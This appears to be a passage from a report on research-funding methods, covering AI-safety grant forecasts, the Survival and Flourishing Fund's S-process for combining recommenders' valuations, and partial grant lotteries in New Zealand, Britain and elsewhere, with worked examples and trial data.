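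The tool was good at spotting outdated claims. It found that Timaeus, a research group whose old appeal was still online, had merged into Resolution, and it estimated that a full grant would add only 3 points. FutureSearch also gave three of the questions to a Claude Code agent, an off-the-shelf AI assistant. The agent accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters and gave ControlAI a 55 per cent chance without a grant, against the tool's 39. But for the GPAI Policy Lab, the agent found favourable evidence the tool had missed, including the chief executive's seat on an EU scientific panel, and estimated 28 per cent, against the tool's 11. FutureSearch reports that its tool beats such agents on thousands of other questions.

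One result can't show who was right, because a 39 per cent forecast is compatible with either success or failure. The 18 forecasts together are a better test. They add up to about six successes if the donor gives nothing and between eight and nine if the donor funds everything. If the outcomes were independent, the count would typically vary by about two through chance alone, so a total of one or thirteen would be evidence against the tool, while seven would be consistent with the forecasts under either funding scenario.

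The outcomes are not independent, though. FutureSearch's published reasoning shows that the tool lowered many of the forecasts because governments and AI companies rarely give outside groups formal credit. If that changes before 2029, most of the forecasts will be too low.

The estimate that $1 million would add 31 points to ControlAI's chances is counterfactual, so no single outcome can confirm it. To test such estimates, a funder would have to randomly choose which of many similar projects to fund, then compare the funded projects with the unfunded ones.

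## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: combining the choices of several recommenders

Since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used the S-process, in which several temporary recommenders each direct a share of the money and software combines their choices. The recommenders don't have to agree, whereas averaging their scores would count against a project that one of them loves and the others dismiss. The S stands for "simulation", because the donor, Jaan Tallinn, can see which grants would result from trusting one recommender more than another before he decides.

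### From valuations to grants

Recommenders serve for one round at a time, though some return. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who served in 2021, 2024 and 2025, has described the work publicly in detail. In 2021 Tallinn chose six recommenders, partly for their varied views and partly at random.

Each recommender states how much each additional dollar to each applicant is worth. In 2021, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between the two. If the first dollar is worth 10, the limit is $200,000 and the curve is a straight line, the 100,000th dollar is worth 5. Recommenders could also assign a value to saving money for a later round.

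Software then simulates the spending. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the software allocates a little money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, it allocated $1,000 per turn. Money from one recommender also counts toward the applicant's total on the other recommenders' curves, so all of them usually value the next dollar less.

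The recommenders look at the result, vote on which applicants to discuss, and revise their valuations until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, Tallinn draws a similar curve for each recommender, showing how much he values the first dollar that person directs and how quickly that value falls as the person directs more. He can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not endorse. In 2023, before the round ended, he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, for which the process recommended $223,000.

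The fund's later announcements describe the valuations and the simulated delegation but do not explain the turns. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund repeats that it designed the process to "favor funding things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and warns that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion.

### Taking turns compared with averaging

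Suppose recommenders A and B hold $300,000 each and spend it in steps of $100,000. They value successive steps to three applicants as follows.

| Recommender | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 5, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 3 |

A goes first.

| Turn | Recommender | Best remaining use | Value to that recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | First step to X | 10 |
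| 2 | B | First step to Z | 9 |
| 3 | A | Second step to X | 6 |
| 4 | B | Second step to Z | 7 |
| 5 | A | First step to Y | 4 |
| 6 | B | Third step to Z | 3 |

X ends with $200,000, Y with $100,000 and Z with $300,000.

If the software averaged the two valuations first, the averages for successive steps would be 7.5, 5 and 1.5 for X; 3, 2 and 0.5 for Y; and 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5 for Z. Funding the six best steps would give each applicant $200,000. Z would get $100,000 less than when recommenders take turns, because averaging in A's zeros halves B's valuations of Z. B values the third step to Z at 3, but its average is 1.5, which is below the 2 for a second step to Y, an applicant that neither recommender ranks first. When recommenders take turns, A's opinion of Z doesn't matter, because B funds Z.

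Z also gains from A's support for X. If B were spending alone, the third $100,000 would go to X, whose first step B values at 5. Since A has already paid for X, B can spend everything on Z.

Turn-taking also lets recommenders use different scales. Mowshowitz complained in 2021 that one person's numbers had no clear relation to another's. If A multiplied every number by ten, turn-taking would give the same result, but a plain average would give $300,000 each to X and Y and nothing to Z.

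Tallinn can also try different delegations and see how the grants change. In this example, giving A $400,000 and B $200,000 would produce $200,000 for each applicant, so moving $100,000 from B to A takes $100,000 from Z and gives it to Y.

### Letting someone else pay

Turn-taking gives recommenders a reason to hide their enthusiasm for projects that others also like. Suppose A pretends that only the first $100,000 to X is useful. A pays for that $100,000, then spends the other two turns on Y. On the last turn, B values a second $100,000 to X at 4 and a third $100,000 to Z at only 3, so B pays for X. Each applicant gets $200,000. B has paid for something that A wanted, and by A's true valuations the grants are now worth 23 instead of 20.

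Mowshowitz noticed this temptation in 2021, when recommenders could watch the likely grants change as they altered their numbers, but he thought everyone resisted it. Part of the reason may be that Tallinn could reduce a recommender's share or not invite that person back, but the process also relies on good faith. Recommenders can also spend strategically without lying. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) explains that he gave low priority to training programmes and other groups that support the field indirectly, partly because he expected other recommenders to favour them.

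The combining rule matters only while money is scarce. If A and B had $600,000 each, taking turns and averaging would both pay for all nine steps and leave $300,000 unspent. The 2021 round was close to this. None of the six recommenders would have given away the whole $9.6 million alone, and Mowshowitz thought an applicant mostly had to seem better than nothing to get funded. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, generally of higher quality. If the Anthropic listing brings large sums to AI safety, funders could return to the conditions of 2021, when the combining rule mattered less than the time available to find and assess projects.

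### One enthusiast is enough, for good or ill

The S-process appeals to funders looking for hits mainly because a project needs only one enthusiastic recommender. Suppose each recommender has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the promise in a strange but excellent proposal. One grantmaker working alone will miss it nine times out of ten. If twelve recommenders judge independently, the chance that at least one sees the promise is about 72 per cent (1 − 0.9^12). If they share friends and information, the chance falls back towards 10 per cent. Like a golden ticket, the rule helps an unusual proposal only if somebody is enthusiastic about it.

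By the same arithmetic, a harmful project has a 72 per cent chance of finding a backer if each of the twelve recommenders has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly enthusiastic about it. This is a version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most mistaken optimist may decide for everyone when many people can each act alone. In the example, if A thought that every step to Z did harm worth 9, turn-taking would still give Z $300,000. Averaging would value the steps at 0, −1 and −3, so Z would get nothing.

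Mowshowitz saw this happen in 2021, when the process funded a group that he considered harmful and had argued against. He suggested letting recommenders enter negative numbers that their colleagues could see. Recommenders could originally keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, but they unanimously gave up this power because not using it would have looked like approval.

Recommenders can now publicly disown a grant, but this does not stop it. In 2025 at least two disowned a grant to Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, which was still due to receive $667,000. At least one disowned a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. Only these two of the 88 listed projects were disowned, so either strong objections are rare or discussion settles most of them. Even so, one recommender's enthusiasm is a weak safeguard for political work, where failure can do harm.

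### The rounds and their tracks

The fund distributed about $2 million in its first S-process round, in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Since 2024 it has divided its recommenders into three tracks, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track focuses on ways to stop AI concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track on ways that AI can help people with little power. All three tracks consider every eligible application.

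The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and its 2025 successor give the totals.

| Track | Estimate for 2024 | Recommended in 2024 | Estimate for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Per recommender in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main (6 people) | $3M to $10M | $11.78M | $6M to $12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom (3 people) | $1M to $3M | $3.29M | $2M to $4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
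| Fairness (3 people) | $1M to $3M | $2.26M | $2M to $4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $1.69M | none | $3.58M | not a person |
| Total | $5M to $15M | $19.01M | $10M to $20M | $34.33M | |

In 2025 the Freedom Track recommended more than three times the top of its estimate, and almost eight times as much per person as the Fairness Track. The fund explained that recommenders often crossed track boundaries, so the labels meant less than before. It did not publish the weight that Tallinn gave to each recommender, which matters a great deal. The S-process therefore involves many recommenders in choosing projects, but one donor still decides who they are and how much each one counts.

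The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated recommender whose valuations are the average of the other recommenders'. It directs money to projects that many of them like a little and none puts first. In 2024 it accounted for all the money recommended for three projects, including $97,000 for the Future Society, an AI policy group. In 2025 it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation. Allocating about a tenth of the money by the average is a sensible hedge, since turn-taking and averaging miss different kinds of project.

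In 2025 the fund also began giving part of its money as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money from others. Applicants chose a rate between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for each outside dollar, and the algorithm gave those who accepted pledges a boost for the outside money they would bring in. Twenty-nine organisations received new pledges totalling $8.83 million and would have to raise about $15.4 million to claim all of it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, chose the lowest rate and needed almost $2.8 million of outside donations to claim its $696,000.

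Pledges may bring in new donors and make groups less dependent on Tallinn. The boost is justified only to the extent that the outside donors would not have given anyway. Pledges also favour groups that are good at fundraising, which do not always have the best ideas.

For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks, with an expected total of $14 million to $28 million, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each themed round has its own recommenders, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and an expected $2 million to $4 million. The fund planned to announce the main results in September and the themed ones by the end of November. It said it added the themed rounds to reach work that earlier rounds had not usually supported. Separate budgets do this more reliably than a general round, where support for animal welfare,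 for example, depends on a recommender caring about it.

### Speculation grants

Only applications that have already won a speculation grant are guaranteed a place in a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 Speculators who, as of February 2025, could approve quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. Each Speculator typically had a budget of $400,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had $200,000 to direct when the programme was new. A recommender can admit an application that no Speculator has backed, but more than 95 per cent of the applications considered in past rounds had a speculation grant.

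Speculation grants save recommenders' time and make the fund faster. A full round takes six to eight months, but most organisations receive a speculation grant within a month of its approval. When the round ends, the fund subtracts the speculation grant from the recommended sum. If the speculation grant was larger, the applicant keeps it.

Like regrantors, Speculators spend their own budgets without a shared algorithm, but the next round's recommenders decide how much each Speculator's budget is refilled. In the fund's example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The recommenders later value the grant at 33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the round is worth 1. Tallinn chooses how much money to put into refilling all the budgets. If he chooses three times the combined value of the speculation grants, Alice gets back $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000 (200,000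 − 50,000 + 99,000).

The refill lets the fund give good judges more money without waiting years for results. However, it rewards Speculators for predicting what recommenders will like, and a Speculator who makes a good grant that the recommenders wrongly dismiss ends up with a smaller budget. Six of the 18 Speculators the fund names also served as recommenders in 2024 or 2025. The fund excludes a recommender's own valuations when it scores that person's speculation grants, but it can't correct for views the person shares with friends among the other recommenders.

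Speculators and recommenders sometimes disagree. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had $260,000 in speculation grants in 2024, although the recommendation in that round was only $53,000. In 2025 it had $235,000 against a recommendation of $85,000. Across the whole list, such excesses totalled $850,000 in 2024 and $590,000 in 2025, less than 5 per cent of the recommended total each time.

### What the work is like

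Recommenders have little time to assess each application. In 2021 Mowshowitz attended four long meetings, spoke with other recommenders and applicants, and spent many more hours reading. Usually only one person investigated an organisation, for a few hours at most, and nobody investigated some of them. He thought some six- or seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little investigation. In 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours and still could not look seriously at every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. The fund asks recommenders only to skim each eligible application.

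If each of the twelve recommenders in 2025 worked 100 hours, they directed about $28,600 per hour of work, compared with roughly $20,000 for the field's professional grantmakers in 2026. The S-process therefore uses less evaluator time per dollar, partly because the recommenders rely on what they already know and what other funders have learned. This partly answers Scott Alexander's question of why Coefficient can't work as quickly. To address the recommenders' lack of time, Mowshowitz proposed hiring assistants to research every applicant before the recommenders started and to check claims afterwards.

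Short investigations make reputation more important. Mowshowitz thought in 2021 that applicants did better if recommenders, or people they trusted, already knew them. Most of the money that year went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, although neither Mowshowitz nor the fund did. He also thought it helped applicants to be easy to understand and avoid visible risks, and that a few ambitious failures would count against them. Although the algorithm was designed to reward enthusiasm, recommenders often looked for reasons to reject applications.

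### Inflated requests

The shape of the valuation curves gave applicants a reason to ask for too much. With a straight-line curve, a recommender keeps paying until the next dollar is worth no more than the best alternative. Call that value the bar. Then

grant = limit × (1 − bar / value of the first dollar)

If the first dollar is worth 10 and the bar is 5, the applicant gets half its limit. An applicant that could use $200,000 gets $100,000, but if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000, it gets $200,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought their corrections fell well short.

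Under this formula, the process could also underfund the best projects. Mowshowitz believed that these were worth many times as much as ordinary ones, but in 2021 nobody entered such large differences. If a recommender privately values an excellent project's first dollar at 100 but enters 10, and the project's limit is $200,000, it gets $100,000 instead of $190,000. A mediocre project with a first dollar valued at 6 and a limit of $1 million gets about $167,000, more than the better project, because the recommender understated that project's value. An easy remedy would be to show recommenders the ratio between their highest and lowest valuations and ask whether they believe it.

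### Lobbying and conflicts of interest

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Tallinn created the fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands. He could then truthfully tell people that the choice was not his, and worry less that they were talking to him to raise money. This shifts the fundraising pressure to the recommenders, who meet applicants and often know them socially. Recommenders serve temporarily and are chosen partly at random, which makes it harder for applicants to know whom to court. They may also stay anonymous, as six of the twelve did in 2024 and three did in 2025, though anonymity stops outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest.

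Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and in 2021 the whole group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but could not fund it. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, and thought this cost Lightcone a lot of money. But others could still fund it, so recusal hurts an applicant less here than on a small panel that needs a majority.

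Recusal leaves many connections between recommenders and applicants in place. In 2025 the Main Track included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The process recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, all but $46,000 of it through the Freedom Track. In 2024 the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz sat, recommended $33,000 for Balsa, the policy group he runs. Under the 2021 rules, none of the three could have directed that money to his own organisation, and the other recommenders may have supported these groups because they admired the work. But they were judging a colleague's organisation while that colleague was judging the rest of the round. A funder could reduce the problem by sending such applications to separate evaluators.

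### How far do the recommenders agree?

The published tables give each track's payments, but not individual recommenders' valuations. They allow a rough comparison.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on the list | 80 | 88 |
| Paid by one track | 54 | 33 |
| Paid by two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| Paid by all three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Paid only by the Synthetic Mean Recommender | 3 | 0 |
| Projects in the ten largest of both the Main and Freedom Tracks | 0 | 2 |
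| Share of Fairness money going to projects that neither other track paid | 93% | 28% |

In 2025 the sums that the Main and Freedom Tracks gave to the same projects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.03. This can't be interpreted like the near-zero agreement among NIH reviewers, whose scores don't affect each other, because a grant from one track reduces the other's reason to fund the same project. In the worked example, B valued X at 5 but gave it nothing because A had already funded it. MATS, the training programme, got $289,000 from the Main Track in 2025 and nothing from the Freedom Track, but Mowshowitz had deliberately left training to others. The lists also omit the applicants that nobody funded, about whom the recommenders probably agreed most.

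The Fairness Track gives better evidence that different panels make different choices. In 2024 nearly all its money went to projects that the other tracks did not fund, including university labs at Brown and Berkeley. This was partly by design, since the tracks had different instructions and the fund chose their members accordingly. In 2025 most Fairness money went to projects that at least one other track also funded, though the other tracks sometimes gave only a few thousand dollars. Separate tracks can bring variety, but it may not last if the recommenders share applications and discuss them together.

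In the second half of 2023, a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, also distributed Tallinn's money to a similar pool of applicants, but with different recommenders. Only 11 of the 34 organisations recommended in the fund's own round also received Lightspeed money. The small overlap could reflect either disagreement between the two sets of recommenders or good coordination, because the fund set its amounts after seeing Lightspeed's, to avoid giving anyone too much.

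A better measurement would not require a new experiment, because recommenders already enter valuations before discussing them and revise them afterwards, and each is free to publish both versions. If most did, anyone could calculate how closely the twelve agreed at the start, how much the meetings brought their valuations closer, and whether projects with one early enthusiast kept that support.

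## Grants drawn by lot in New Zealand and Britain

The S-process funds a project if one recommender strongly supports it. Evaluators have less to decide in a partial lottery, where they only have to agree that an application is good enough to enter a random draw. Partial lotteries are based on evidence that reviewers can identify weak applications but rank strong ones poorly.

Funders use two main lottery designs. Suppose a funder receives 100 applications and has money for 20. With a quality bar, reviewers might reject 40 applications and enter the other 60 in a draw, giving each a one in three chance. With a middle band, they might fund the ten best, reject the 60 weakest, and draw the last ten winners from the remaining 30. A quality bar saves more time because reviewers only have to decide whether each application passes, but an application that every reviewer loved gets the same odds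 as one that barely passed. A middle band guarantees funding for the reviewers' favourites, including any they favoured out of prejudice.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand, the government's funder of medical research, has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among applications that meet a quality bar. The grants fund ideas too new to have the supporting data required for the council's ordinary grants. Each is worth NZ$150,000 (roughly US$100,000 when the first survey of the scheme was published) for up to two years, and together they make up about 2 per cent of the council's spending.

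*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is workable and could transform its field. A spreadsheet assigns a random number to each application with at least two yes votes, and the council funds these applications from the lowest number up until the money runs out.

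| Year | Applications | Rejected by the panel | Lost the draw | Won a grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The draw mattered less than the scheme's reputation suggests. Panels rejected 78 per cent of the applications, and about two-thirds of those that passed won a grant. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every application that passed, so it didn't need a draw. The panels' instructions may help unusual projects more than the draw does, because members have to look for untested ideas instead of scoring general merit.

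The council also surveyed 325 of its applicants, and 126 replied. Of these, 63 per cent thought a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent would accept one for other types of grant. Several said they supported a draw only if all the applications in it were about equally good, and ten suggested funding outstanding applications first.

Among applicants from 2013 to 2018 who answered the survey, 78 per cent of winners approved of the draw, compared with 44 per cent of those the panel had rejected. Winners were also more likely to reply. If every group had replied at the same rate, overall approval would have been about 50 per cent. The 2019 applicants answered before they knew their results, and 74 per cent of them approved.

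### Comparing winners with losers

A draw leaves a funder with a group of applicants who were as good as the winners, on average, but got no grant. AI safety grantmakers have no such group when they estimate what would have happened without their money.

Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used the New Zealand draw in this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years and compared those who won with those who passed the panel but lost the draw. They measured the rate ratio, the winners' rate of output divided by the losers', so 1 means no difference.

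| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The intervals are too wide to be much use, since a grant might have cut a researcher's publications by a third or raised them by almost two-fifths. In a summary from the Health Economics Research Centre at Oxford (HERC), Philip Clarke, a member of the team, said the results were inconclusive but called the study an important proof of concept.

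Even a precise estimate near 1 would not have shown that the grants were wasted, because untested ideas may take more than four years to succeed and applicants who lost the draw could look for money elsewhere. Everyone in the trial had passed the same panels, so it could measure only the effect of receiving a grant, not how a lottery compares with a panel's choices.

The effect of a grant is harder to isolate without a draw. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, also found no detectable effect on publications or citations, although winners later brought in more research income. The study adjusted statistically for differences between winners and losers, but the panels may have noticed strengths that the adjustment did not account for.

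*Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science funding holds true*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), explains how comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off can mislead. Narrow losers who applied again went on to have a higher citation impact than narrow winners, probably because people tend to reapply when their research is going well. A lottery makes winners and losers comparable at the time of the draw, but researchers still have to follow every loser, including those who never apply again.

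### The British Academy's small grants

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a larger trial in 2022 with its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000 over up to two years. Fellows of the academy check each application against a quality bar, and a draw decides among those that pass. One reason for the change was that assessors struggled to find time for the work, as Swain (2022) admitted from experience in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method*.

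The first two lottery rounds drew 1,702 applications, 32 per cent more than in the year before, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023). By early 2025 a round attracted more than 1,100, compared with about 600 before the lottery. In the 2025–26 round the British Academy made 244 awards worth £2.2 million from over 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19 per cent. SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026) reports that the rate had earlier been 27 per cent on about 900 applications a round, and that Ken Emond, who runs the academy's research awards, had expected the success rate to rise. About 60 per cent of applications have passed the bar in each round, so an applicant who passes now has roughly a one in three chance in the draw.

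The lottery probably caused much of the growth. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…*, 2025) compared the change in applications for these grants with the change for two of the academy's fellowships that did not use a lottery, to remove any trend that affected all three schemes. They attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the switch. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, most steeply among Asian and British Asian researchers.

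The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, had not expected this effect. He told Times Higher Education (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025) that announcing a lottery had encouraged people who used to rule themselves out. The share of applicants who were not white had risen from 25 to 35 per cent, and their share of awards from 19 to 34 per cent. Because their share of awards had almost caught up with their share of applicants, the draw itself seemed to have helped, as well as the wider pool.

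Later figures in the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) support only the effect of the wider pool.

| Group | Before the lottery | Since the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British, share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British, share of awards | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British, share of applications | 3% | 4% |
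| Black or Black British, share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards to people outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or working independently | 85% | 87% |

Both ethnic groups still win a smaller share of awards than of applications, by the same margin as before. A fair draw would not systematically produce this gap, so it must come from luck or from the Fellows' decisions about which applications met the quality bar. Nearly all the gain in these figures came from a change in who applied.

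The academy also wanted to reduce its assessors' workload. Anna Vignoles, director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps pay for the grants, says the trial has done so, but the announcement includes no figures for hours. A yes-or-no judgement is quicker than a ranking, but applications rose by 70 per cent, so the total time falls only if the average time spent on each falls by more than 41 per cent.

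In April 2025 the academy extended the trial to 2028, because three years were too short to show the results of two-year grants. It is working with Barnett and Clarke on an analysis of the outcomes. Its publications so far cover who applies and who wins.

A wider pool is good in itself if able people had been staying away, but it doesn't show that the research improved. The pass rate stayed at 60 per cent, but Fellows may judge each batch against itself, so the new applicants could still be stronger or weaker than the old ones. The academy also switched the whole scheme at once, so it has no projects from the same years that a panel chose by rank. Comparing winners and losers of the draw can show what £10,000 does for a researcher, but not whether the old method would have chosen better projects.

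### Lotteries for the middle band

The University of Leeds ran a draw among middle-band applications in 2023 to fund projects on research culture. Davies and Ingram (2023), in *A partially randomised approach to internal funding allocation*, report that pairs of reviewers answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 26 applications. Fourteen applications failed, and six got a yes on every question and were funded outright. The other six got a yes on all but one question and entered the draw, though there was money for only one of them.

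Some reviewers disliked having to answer yes or no, and one noticed that every yes lowered the other applicants' chances. Three of the 12 applicants who gave feedback said the use of chance had put them off, and one of them wanted to know how the university had trained its "model of randomisation". The university had used a short script that shuffled a list. The organisers had also planned to draw again if the winners' gender, race, disability or career stage looked biased, which would have given them some control over a choice meant to be left to chance.

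Switzerland uses the method on a far larger scale. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes the statistical model behind it, which gives each application a range of plausible quality instead of a fixed rank. The foundation draws a provisional line at the last application it could afford. It funds applications whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and may draw lots among the rest. Austria's national science fund uses a similar mixture in its 1000 Ideas programme for risky research, where a jury picks some winners and others are drawn by lot. In Germany, the Volkswagen Foundation has drawn lots among proposals that met its standard, and a Hamburg foundation for innovation in universities draws lots before the review to decide who may submit a full application. A Chinese digest of a *Nature* feature,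 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026), reports that under the Hamburg rule women's share of awards rose from 38 to about 47 per cent, and the estimated cost of review fell by about 68 per cent. Review costs less because most applicants' plans, including good ones, are never read.

Lotteries remain rare in Britain. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) describes the eight measures that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, adopted in September 2026 to cope with a very large number of applications. They include limits on how many applications a university may submit, sifting by staff and AI-assisted assessment, but no lottery.

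### The argument from wasted effort

Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two of the researchers who found that NIH scores poorly predict the later output of strong applications, proposed a modified lottery in 2016. They argued that funders should stop paying people to rank good applications if scores can't separate them. In a 2019 paper in *PLOS Biology*, Gross and Bergstrom modeled scientists competing for grants by putting work into proposals, much of which only moves one good proposal ahead of another. When a funder can pay for only a few proposals, the wasted effort may be worth about as much as the science that the grants support.

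Suppose 100 equally able people compete for ten grants, each worth $50,000 to the winner. An applicant who polishes a proposal more than the others moves up the ranking, but if everyone polishes equally, the ranking stays the same. Applicants win $5,000 each on average, so it can be worthwhile for them to keep polishing until they have each done nearly $5,000 worth of work. Together, they then do almost $500,000 worth of work to compete for $500,000 in grants.

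If the funder instead draws lots among all proposals that clear a bar, and clearing it takes $1,000 worth of work, applicants gain nothing by polishing further. The 100 applicants then do $100,000 worth of work in total, so the lottery saves up to $400,000 worth.

This result assumes that the number of applicants stays the same. In a lottery, applying is worthwhile as long as the chance of winning, multiplied by $50,000, exceeds the $1,000 cost of applying. With ten grants, that remains true until there are 500 applicants, who together spend $500,000, which wipes out the saving. Real applicants are less calculating than this, but applications to the British Academy have roughly doubled since it introduced its lottery. A funder that wants the saving also has to limit entry or make the form very short.

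Most of New Zealand's applicants didn't save time either. The typical applicant spent ten days on an Explorer Grant proposal, and 75 per cent said the draw made no difference to how long they took. This fits the theory, because they still had to impress a panel that rejected almost four in five. Some of that time was useful, because writing a plan can improve the research.

### What a lottery throws away

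The main objection to a draw is that it ignores any information in the scores. Suppose 200 applications pass the bar, the funder can afford 100, and the 10 with the best results would count as hits. A draw would fund five hits on average. If scores and results are normally distributed and correlate at only 0.2 among these applications, funding the better-scoring half would give between six and seven, about a third more.

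The size of this loss depends on whether the scores predict hits in particular. If reviewers mark down very new ideas, as they did at the medical school, and most hits begin as very new ideas, the correlation between scores and hits could be zero or even negative. A draw would then do as well as the reviewers or better. In Li and Agha's NIH data, however, grants with better scores produced more high-impact papers. Neither study looked at AI safety.

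虎嗅网 also reports a related objection from philosophers of science, that a project's worth depends partly on how it fits with existing methods and open questions, which experts can consider but a draw leaves out. In AI safety, for example, a draw might fund four near-identical projects on detecting deception and none on verifying treaties, an imbalance that a programme director at ARPA-E would notice. A funder could reduce the problem by holding a separate draw for each topic, but someone would still have to choose the topics.

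Lotteries can also be politically unpopular. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, agreed with Fang and Casadevall but thought lotteries had spread slowly because agency staff and politicians found them unpalatable. A former head of Australia's medical research council had publicly mocked the idea. This matters less for most AI safety money because private donors don't answer to voters, but a donor may still dislike explaining why a favourite project lost a draw.

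Despite these drawbacks, a draw makes funders' choices less alike. If a good project passes the bar at two funders, and each can pay for a third of what passes, the project has a five in nine chance of winning at least one grant through two independent draws (1 − 2/3 × 2/3). If both funders instead rank applications in the same way, a project below the funding line at one will be below it at the other. But a draw helps only projects that pass the bar, so it can't help a kind of work that every funder's reviewers are prejudiced against.

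### Drawing lots only where judgements overlap

A funder can keep most of the information in its scores by drawing lots only among applications that it can't tell apart. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder that fully trusts a statistical model of its scores never gains expected quality from a draw, because a draw averages over several possible choices and an average can't beat the best of them. This weakens the case for the Swiss method, which draws lots on the basis of such a model. Goldberg and colleagues therefore assume only that the funder knows a range for each application, such as its lowest and highest score, but not where in that range its true quality lies.

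The funder can tell which of two applications is better only if their ranges don't overlap. Under the MERIT method, a funder never accepts an application while rejecting another whose range lies wholly above the first one's. Within that limit, the method sets the odds of funding to do as well as possible in the worst case, where the true ranking is the one that makes the funder's choices look worst.

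The table applies the method to four invented applications.

| Application | Lowest and highest score | Chance if there is one grant | Chance if there are two grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 to 9 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Q | 4 to 8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| R | 3 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| S | 3 to 6 | 0 | 1/3 |

With two grants, P must be among the best two proposals, because only Q could be better. The other could be Q, R or S. If the funder chose P and Q, and the other was really R, it would have picked only one of the best two. If it funds P and draws the second grant by lot, with equal odds for Q, R and S, it picks 1⅓ of the best two on average, whichever of the three is among them. An ordinary lottery among all four would leave P out half the time and fund R or S in its place.

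In the table, Q's chance also drops from a half to a third when the funder gets more money, because R and S become serious rivals. This would be hard to explain to Q, but Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule that is best in their worst-case sense can always avoid it.

On simulated reviews modelled on Swiss grants and two AI conferences, MERIT selected about as many of the best applications as the other methods on average, and more in the worst case. It sorted more than 10,000 applications in under five minutes on a laptop. The difficulty is choosing the range for each application. If a funder uses the lowest and highest scores, an extra reviewer can widen the range but never narrow it, so more reviews can lead to more decisions by lot. Ranges based on the uncertainty of the average score would narrow as reviewers are added.

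Wide ranges can help high-variance work. A proposal that gets a 2 and a 9 averages 5.5, which usually means rejection, but its range overlaps those of much better-scoring proposals, which may get it into the draw. This also gives one eccentric reviewer a lot of power over a proposal's chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) addresses this by making the chance of a grant rise gradually with the score, which limits how much any single review can change the odds.

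### Too few grants to count the hits

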